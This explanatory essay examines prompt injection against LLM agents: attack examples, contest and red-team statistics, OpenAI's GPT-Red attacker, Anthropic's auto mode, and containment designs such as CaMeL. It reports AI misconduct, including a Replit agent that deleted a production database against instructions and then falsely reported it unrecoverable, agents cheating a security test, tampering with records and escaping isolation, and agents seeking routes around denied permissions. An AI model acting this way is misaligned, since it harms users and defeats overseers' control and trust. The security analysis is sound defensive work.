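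Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, observes that vendors often advertise filtering products that catch 95% of attacks, a rate that in web security is "very much a failing grade". If each hostile email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker could send twenty at almost no cost and would succeed once on average.

### The permissions that make an agent useful

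The "lethal trifecta" shifts attention from the model to the permissions around it. Removing any one of the private data, the untrusted content or the outgoing channel prevents the theft, but it also takes away much of what makes the mail assistant useful. Without private data, the assistant can't check a customer's question against the contract, and without mail from outsiders it has little to summarise. If it can't send anything out, the employee has to send every reply herself.

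Narrowing its access to the company's files would help less than one might expect, because a mailbox alone can meet all three conditions. It holds private emails and password-reset messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail.

Willison lists well over a dozen products in which people found this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The same weakness kept turning up in products from companies with large security teams, as you would expect if the design is at fault. But the vendors also stopped these particular attacks without fixing the weakness in the model, as those who consider the risk manageable would expect.

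Vendors can only close routes in products they control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, encourages users to combine tools from different makers. A user might connect one tool that reads private documents and another that loads web pages. The user now has the trifecta, though neither maker built it. Willison concludes that vendors can't protect people who mix tools like this, and that these users have to avoid the combination themselves. That is hard for users who have never heard of the trifecta.

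The trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover other harms. For example, an agent that can't send anything out can still delete files on a stranger's instructions.

### Why a model is not a fallible colleague

The security expert Bruce Schneier has stated this view bluntly. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier on Security, August 2025), he discussed a demonstration in which the researcher Bargury shared a document containing hidden text with a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, it searched the drive for API keys (credentials that let programs use a service) and leaked them through the address of an image. Schneier concluded that there are "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

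"Secure" is an absolute standard here that few systems of any kind would meet. Under the ISO/IEC definition of safety, people would still have to ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable. One answer is OpenAI's hope for an agent as trustworthy as a careful colleague, a comparison that Schneier and Barath Raghavan challenged in January 2026.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security, opens with a drive-through customer who orders a meal and the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would hand over the money. People have instincts about tone and motive, remember who has cheated them, and are trained in procedures by their employers. They also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop when something feels wrong. An LLM reduces all this context to similarity between texts. It also tends to answer when a worker would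 ask the manager.

The essay acknowledges that people fall for elaborate deceptions. A caller who posed as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But that took a long phone call with each manager, whereas the essay describes models that give way to flattery or false urgency. It offers no measurements of people or models, so its claim that LLMs are "far more gullible than people" is a judgement about the models of early 2026.

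The essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but leaves open whether anyone can build an LLM that is immune to it. These statements are consistent only if the first is about today's models, and the essay does say that general safeguards are impossible with those. It attributes some of the weakness to training choices, such as rewarding models for being agreeable. To that extent, it supports the claim that training makes LLMs hazardous more than the claim that their design does, and better training could weaken its case.

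Schneier and Raghavan propose a trilemma in which an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of these at once. They would train a drive-through agent narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager, which makes it fast and secure but not very smart. The trilemma is a rule of thumb that they don't derive from anything, but it describes the mail assistant's difficulty well. The assistant has to be smart to be useful, so making it secure means giving up speed by having the employee approve its actions.

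In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (February 2026), Schneier, Brodt and colleagues described prompt injection as the first step in a longer sequence and argued that understanding the sequence gives defenders countermeasures. An attacker whose injection succeeds still has to reach something valuable and get it out, and defenders can intervene at those later steps.

### OWASP's report on agents

In June 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a new edition of its report on AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats. The new one lists known software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. OWASP links prompt injection to six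 of its ten categories and blames the architecture of LLMs.

Six categories out of ten is a count of types of risk, so it doesn't show how many actual failures began with an injection. One of the most prominent apparently did not. In March 2026 an attack bot used a compromised tool in another company's build system to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks. The bot then released two versions with a hidden back door, and people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in about three hours. The same kind of theft could have happened to a package unrelated to LLMs.

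Two flaws in programming agents are more troubling for anyone who relies on containment. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps a list of harmless commands that the agent may run without asking. An attacker who tampered with the agent's environment could make a listed command do something harmful, and Cursor would approve it automatically. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could change the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area meant to confine it. Both were errors in conventional software, which programmers know how to correct, but such errors matter more if the model can't protect itself.

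OWASP also describes a 2025 failure that involved no attacker. A programming assistant made by Replit deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. Help Net Security notes that an attacker would exploit the same permissions through an injection. OWASP concludes that companies should stop assigning AI safety and AI security to separate teams.

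### "Do not deploy" and "deploy with care"

People who consider LLMs hazardous as built differ in what they recommend. Greshake claimed that companies could not safely deploy the models available in March 2023 at all, and that doing so would endanger any data entrusted to the models. He did not think the technology was dead, and his warning applied to the models of that time, so better models or defences could make it obsolete.

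The strong claim that LLMs are hazardous as built is too broad because it treats safety as a property of the model alone. If a museum uses an LLM to sort public event listings into categories, and a person checks the result before it goes online, an attacker who took complete control of the model would learn no secrets and could do little beyond wasting that person's time. Greshake worried, correctly, that companies would not stop at such uses.

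The moderate claim is that an organisation should deploy an LLM only where it could tolerate an attacker taking control of it. David C holds this position, and Rescorla in effect does too when he advises treating the model as malicious. A company can apply this test by imagining that the sender of a hostile email has the assistant's permissions for an afternoon. A florist might lose some delivery addresses and have to apologise to customers. A law firm might lose its clients' secrets, in which case it should restrict the assistant until it could tolerate the damage, or do without it.

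This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since they too put the main defences outside the model. The two views differ mostly on what to do when nobody has built those defences. On the moderate hazard view, the agent should stay off until someone has shown that a security compromise would be tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the benefits lost by waiting. They later admitted that they had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions, which supports the hazard side.

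The moderate claim is also more likely than the strong one to remain true if defences improve. If models came to resist nearly all injections, a florist could reasonably use the assistant more freely, but a law firm would still need to know what happens when an injection succeeds.

### Danger that comes from training

The Replit assistant did its damage without any hostile text, and some researchers think such behaviour is the larger problem. They go beyond the earlier claim that a model has only the protection its developer trains into it, and argue that training itself can produce dangerous behaviour.

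Paul Christiano made this case in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. In the lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

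His argument starts from how companies train agents. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, a Bulgarian news report on the first lecture, he said that training scores a system's actions and moves it towards whatever earns a higher score. The system may then look for loopholes in its instructions. If the developers penalise cheating, it may learn to hide the cheating better. In time it may treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

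Christiano's main example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fakti reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them took part in the actions against Hugging Face. According to Christiano, as reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents were cheating to get a good mark on a security test and tampered with records in the process.

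The incident is good evidence that agents trained to score well can break out of a test environment and coordinate with one another, but much weaker evidence about a takeover. In the summary accompanying the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin acknowledge that these agents did not regard people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Christiano described the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale" in an October press session covered by BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He expects irreversible harm to become possible if companies train far more powerful systems, which do not exist yet, in the same way on a wider range of tasks.

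He regards any figure for the chance of an AI takeover as personal opinion, because he has no quantitative model and no similar past events to count. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at about 50%. He hopes the true chance is much lower, but considers it "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action. Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

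Nobody can check such numbers against a record, which is the objection Narayanan and Kapoor raise to forecasts of AI catastrophe in general. The case for taking the warning seriously therefore depends on the mechanism he describes. Developers can test parts of that mechanism today, for instance by checking whether agents penalised for cheating stop cheating or just become harder to catch.

Prompt injection and cheating are separate problems, so solving one would not necessarily solve the other. A model could ignore every hostile email telling it to send the contract to a stranger and still cheat on a task its own developer had set. Containment helps with both problems, but it is harder when the agent itself is looking for a way out. In the July test, the agents got past the restrictions OpenAI had set to isolate them from the internet.

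Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, and he calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, but he does not advise everyone to stop using AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also sees risks in going without AI systems while other people, companies and countries use them. The danger he describes depends mainly on how a few companies train their most capable models, so an office that switches off its mail assistant does very little to reduce it.

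## How well models now resist hostile instructions

Greshake's argument about filters left open how many variations of a hostile message an attacker has to send before one gets through, which researchers and AI companies have since measured on a large scale. In 2025, determined attackers broke nearly every defence they tried. By December 2026, the most resistant models withstood fifteen attacks about 98% of the time, while some models that anyone can download failed almost every time.

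Each of these figures depends on the rules of its test, such as what the attacker knows, how many tries they get and what counts as success. Two tests of the same model can produce rates that differ tenfold without either being wrong.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks against it and count how many succeed. Anyone can repeat the test, and every model faces the same attacks. But developers can tune a defence to the listed attacks, and a real attacker who is blocked will try something else.

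*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In most of the adaptive attacks, a program repeatedly proposed several hostile texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to propose the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts. In another, reinforcement learning adjusted the attacking model after each score. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

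| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | 100% |
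| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| Separate filter | Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The table doesn't rank the defences, because they faced different tasks. The attackers also had ample computing power and used the filters' confidence scores, advantages a criminal might not have. Comparing these results with those from fixed tests is more informative. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. On a fixed list of attacks, as few as 1% succeeded against defences of this kind. Against MetaSecAlign, 2% of attacks on a fixed list succeeded, compared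 with 96% for the attackers in the table.

Even an adaptive test can miss weaknesses if all its attacks are automated. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Similar trained defences had already failed in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images did not protect models for long. Researchers got meaningful robustness only when they generated new attacks against the model as it trained. OpenAI later tried this with language models at a much larger scale.

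### A contest with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, has run several public contests. The Decoder reported that in one held in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, more than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every system failed at least once. A later contest, held with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies, covered only instructions planted by outsiders. NIST, which houses the US institute, calls such contests a "unique way to assess" security under attack.

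Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They had built 41 scenarios: 18 with agents using tools such as email, 15 with agents doing programming, and 8 with agents operating a screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's answer also gave the user no sign of what had happened.

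The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Only about 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants made about 12,000 of them and found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. (The final results left out four scenarios from a trial round.) They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate of a typical attempt therefore understates what many attackers can achieve if they keep trying. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

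The published rates are lower because they count only attacks that also stayed hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those met the concealment requirement. In the other half, an alert user might have noticed something, though perhaps only after the damage was done.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor rewording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the same attack can work on many companies' products.

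More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between resistance to hostile instructions and scores on a hard science exam was weak and could have been due to chance. A model's family, and so presumably its training, mattered more.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

In July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described an OpenAI model whose only job is to attack other models. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn by competing. Each round has the following steps:

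1. Software selects a task for a defender, a place where an outsider's text could enter, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks give it no reward if it has broken the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
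4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.
5. Training adjusts both models, and another round begins.

The reward for finishing the task matters because without it, a defender could resist every attack by ignoring all incoming mail, which would make it useless. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, but with several it learned to probe each for its own weaknesses. When a defender learned to resist one method, the attacker's success rate dipped until the attacker found another.

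OpenAI spent about as much computing power on training GPT-Red, its attacking model, as on the reinforcement learning for its recent main models. *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that the model found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. Access to the target explains part of that gap. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

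GPT-Red was also tested on a real target, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For the hardest test, Wallace and colleagues withheld the most effective attacks, whole sets of tasks and the entire field of programming agents from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in these groups, so a substantial share still succeeded. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. The model also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 contest, after a manual check removed one grading error.

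Training can make models much more resistant to attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning to make it treat an outsider's plan as its own. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack, and Ye and colleagues, whose work on role confusion helps explain why it works, found it independently. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

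OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. That figure is little evidence of how well the mail assistant would resist hostile instructions in a stranger's email. Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved".

### Claude Opus 5 and auto mode

Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a fixed test and three tests meant to imitate attackers who adapt. The fixed test contains 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan contest with 28 scenarios, selected because they worked on many models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0%. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

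Anthropic ran the same attacks on its competitors' models. Within fifteen attempts, the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This is hard to reconcile with the large improvement OpenAI had measured. The two companies' tests used different scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, but the result also suggests that training against one attacker only partly protects a model against others. GPT-5.6 had resisted all the human attacks from the older contest, yet attacks from a newer collection still exposed weaknesses, which is a good reason to replace fixed tests often.

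The three other tests produced the following results for Opus 5 with its extended reasoning switched on.

| Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards outside the model | With safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
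| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios |

The browser result's 3.70% is a share of attempts, so it is not directly comparable with 0 of 129, which counts scenarios. Measured by scenario, the change is from 11 to none.

The safeguard in the browser test was auto mode, which has two layers. Probes inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A classifier checks what the agent is about to do and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. If the mail assistant had similar safeguards, the probes might catch the stranger's paragraph, and if they missed it, the classifier might still stop the email carrying the contract.

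An attack has to get past both layers. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, one in a hundred would get past both, but their mistakes may well be related. For example, a request to send this month's invoice to the accountant's new address looks ordinary both when it arrives and when the agent acts on it. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks could beat several combined filters. Anthropic calls its browser test adaptive but does not say whether the professional attackers who wrote its attacks could rework them against auto mode.

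The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributed much of the success to the new model, though it explained that the result of zero successful attacks applied only with auto mode on. Results for older models suggest that auto mode was mostly responsible. Attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards, but in only one with auto mode.

The same test shows that results can carry over poorly from one setting to another. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, came second on Gray Swan's fixed test, where attackers had a 2.6% success rate after fifteen attempts. In the browser, without safeguards, 29.7% of individual attempts against it succeeded.

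### What fifteen attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the fixed test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time (p), and the attacker gets 15 attempts (k). The chance that all 15 fail is 0.998^15, or about 97%, which leaves about a 3% chance that at least one succeeds. Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

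Other models show the same gap. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without safeguards, and that attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, fixed test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
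| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed test | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure because attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeating an attack where the model is strong achieves little. In a hypothetical set of thirty scenarios, suppose that no attack ever works in twenty-nine and that each attempt works 6% of the time in the last one. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.2%. After fifteen attempts, the attacker has about a 60% chance of success in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, for an average of 2.0%. These averages match both of Anthropic's figures.

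The browser test shows this clustering in real data. If the 3.70% success rate had been the same in every scenario, ten attempts per scenario would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They broke 11, and more than 40% of the attempts in those 11 succeeded. In the test with the screen, every success came from a single scenario. A company whose agent does a task like the one in that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests, and other companies face a lower one.

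But an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so the overall chance of success can exceed what the formula predicts from the first attempt. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with one that could revise its attack after each attempt. The one that revised succeeded more often with the same number of attempts, especially when that number was large. A rate measured with fifteen prepared attacks can't simply be extended to an attacker who makes a thousand attempts and learns from them.

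Auto mode's zero failures in the browser test's 129 scenarios rule out, by the usual 95% standard, failure rates above about 2.3% in similar scenarios, but not lower rates. If the true rate were 2.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 scenarios would be 0.977^129, or about 5%. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a limit of about 0.2%, but the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but Anthropic selected them, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

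### The autumn's models

Published failure rates kept falling after July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan test. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted outsiders' instructions in 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%, which is an eighteenfold reduction in the failure rate, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red's automated tests, and OpenAI had also trained Astra with the GPT-Red method, so the figure measures the model's resistance to a familiar kind of attacker.

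Until recently, anyone comparing developers had to combine tests that measured different things. In May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI published them for one, Google published none for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on a public set of 97 tasks.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched at the start of December, scores models from many developers on the same scale. According to iAfrica, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models ranked close behind. At the other end of the scale, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

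In about a year, Google's models went from worst in the 2025 contest to best in the tracker. Argon's 2.3% and Opus 5's 2.0% in July may reflect different attacks, because Gray Swan renews its scenarios. Part of the gap between hosted and open-weight models may come from filters that companies run around the models they host. People who download a model have to add such protection themselves, so a high attack success rate for the bare model matters most to them.

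Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also sells testing services to AI companies, including the tool Anthropic used for its programming and screen tests. Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop new tests, but one of its models still received the tracker's worst injection score.

### From a test to a real attack

In some ways the tests are harsher than real life. Contestants in the Gray Swan study could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the mail assistant would have to guess what the employee will ask and which tools are available. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have one chance to influence the agent, and warn against using them to estimate how often real attacks occur. Anthropic makes a similar point about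 its adaptive tests, adding that an outsider who keeps trying is more likely to be noticed.

This last argument is weaker for popular products. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, set up a mailbox and practise attacks without the victim seeing the failures. GPT-Red did something similar with the vending machine, although OpenAI had supplied the simulation. If the copy is close enough to the target, the victim receives only the attack that worked.

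In other ways the tests are too gentle. Most let the attacker plant only one piece of text, whereas a real correspondent can reply, adapt and build trust over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a study of 15 models which suggests that this difference matters. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, and the ranking of the models also changed. The messages came from the user's side of the conversation, which makes the study closer to a test of jailbreaks, and Cisco sells security products. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on single-message scores to predict how well a model will resist a longer attack.

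A test also measures only how often an attack works once it reaches the model, which is one part of the risk. The average success rate is a useful guide for attackers who target many agents at once. If someone sent one message to each of a million agents, and it worked as often as a typical attempt on Opus 5 in the fixed test, about 2,000 agents would obey. The clustering of successes doesn't change that expected number. The share of scenarios that anyone managed to break is more informative for an attacker with a single valuable target and months to prepare.

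### What the lower rates change

The fall in attack success rates strengthens the case that the risk is manageable. In May 2026, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Anthropic's browser agent without safeguards, and by late July in 3.70% against its successor. Developers now have a training method that keeps generating new attacks for models to learn from, which the failed defences of 2025 lacked. Greshake's 2023 statement that nobody knew how to mitigate prompt injections is out of date.

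None of these studies put office workers in the same scenarios to see how many would forward the contract, so it is unknown whether models are easier to fool than people. A model that resists 99.8% of attacks may already be harder to fool than a tired employee, and Schneier and Raghavan's judgement that models are far more gullible than people may no longer be true of the best models.

Those who consider LLMs unsafe by default can reply that a model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a programming test without outside safeguards, but attackers given as many attempts usually succeeded against the same model when it operated a computer through its screen. A low failure rate is also compatible with David C's view that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, since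 training can improve a model's judgement without turning it into a rule. But the rates don't prove that view, because they would look much the same if developers were gradually fixing the problem.

The December tracker lists rates of 2.3% and 94.3% for models that share the same basic design, which suggests that this design alone does not make LLMs unsafe by default. A developer's training choices and the software around the model evidently matter a great deal. A company that picks an open-weight model for its price or privacy may therefore be taking on a risk that buyers of the best hosted models largely avoid.

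Lower rates help the florist more than the law firm. If the florist's assistant receives fifty clumsy hostile emails a year and obeys 0.2% of them, it will be fooled about once in ten years. Such an average is not very reassuring for the law firm, because a thief who wants one client's file can practice for weeks on a copy of the assistant before sending a single email.

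## Whether surrounding software can limit the damage

Tests of resistance measure how often attacks succeed but not what the attacker gains, which depends mostly on the software around the model. Containment means assuming that someone will eventually deceive the model and using ordinary programs to restrict what it may then do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends this approach, so even the company that built GPT-Red does not rely on training alone. The guide advises companies to treat everything an agent retrieves as untrusted and to prevent such text from authorising a serious action by itself. It also advises them to estimate an agent's "blast radius", the harm that remains possible with every control in force.

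### Least privilege and sandboxes

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) take the principle of least privilege from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, along with two other rules. Software should check every access to a resource, including repeated ones, and security measures should not be so tiresome that people switch them off. Zhang and colleagues propose splitting an assistant into a permanent agent, which keeps the user's personal data and never deals with outsiders, and a temporary agent that it creates for each task. The temporary agent gets only the data that the task needs and disappears afterwards, so an injection can't carry over into the next task.

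In the mail assistant, the temporary agent that summarises the overnight messages would have access to those messages but not to file search. The stranger's paragraph could still contain a request for the contract, but the agent would have no way to find it.

It is hard to know in advance what a task needs. Companies usually grant an agent permission to use a tool, but the danger often lies in what the agent uses it for. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription is about to lapse, and renews it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes the same problem and adds that agents look for another route when they are denied permission.

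A sandbox restricts where a program can act, whatever it is trying to do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the folder the user is working in, and Claude Code asks the user before a command contacts a new internet domain. The agent can work within those limits without asking permission, and Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

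The limits have gaps. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file tools and any tools connected through MCP run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic also warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Sandbox software can also have flaws, like the one OWASP described in Codex CLI. Sandboxes suit programming well because most of the work happens in one folder. They do less for a mail assistant, which would leak the contract through the outgoing mail it needs for its job.

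### Permissions that fall as the model reads

Willison and Bista's rule, under which a model that reads a stranger's text keeps only the stranger's privileges, works less well when the model has already read something private. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to look up the current price list and then answer a customer's query. When the assistant opens the query, the price list is already in the text the model is continuing. If the list is confidential, removing file search at that point won't protect it, so the software must also restrict outgoing mail or start a new session without the list. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, allows the opposite order, in which an agent may browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

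If an agent's permissions can only be reduced, it can do less and less as a long job goes on. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related problem called label creep. In most of the simulations, five agents shared a job of twenty tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Any agent that received such data carried a "sensitive" label from then on, as did anything it passed to other agents. Gregory and colleagues counted the tool calls that ended up under the label, because a security policy might block them.

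Linking agents directly, using more of them, and giving the sensitive work to only a few all slowed the spread of labels, but no arrangement stopped it. A practical system therefore needs a safe way to remove labels, so a person or a program must sometimes decide that labelled data is harmless. The simulation involved no LLM and counted labelled actions rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much work a real assistant would lose.

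### CaMeL and the mail assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, attaches labels to individual pieces of data instead of to the whole agent. It extends the "dual LLM" design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, in which one model plans and another reads. Suppose the employee tells the mail assistant to send Priya the contract she asked for in her last message. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

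1. A planning model sees the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: get Priya's last message, find the document's name and her address in it, fetch the document, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs the name and the address, the interpreter gives the message to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools, and it has to answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
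4. The interpreter stores each answer with tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. For outgoing mail, the policy might require an address that the company already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

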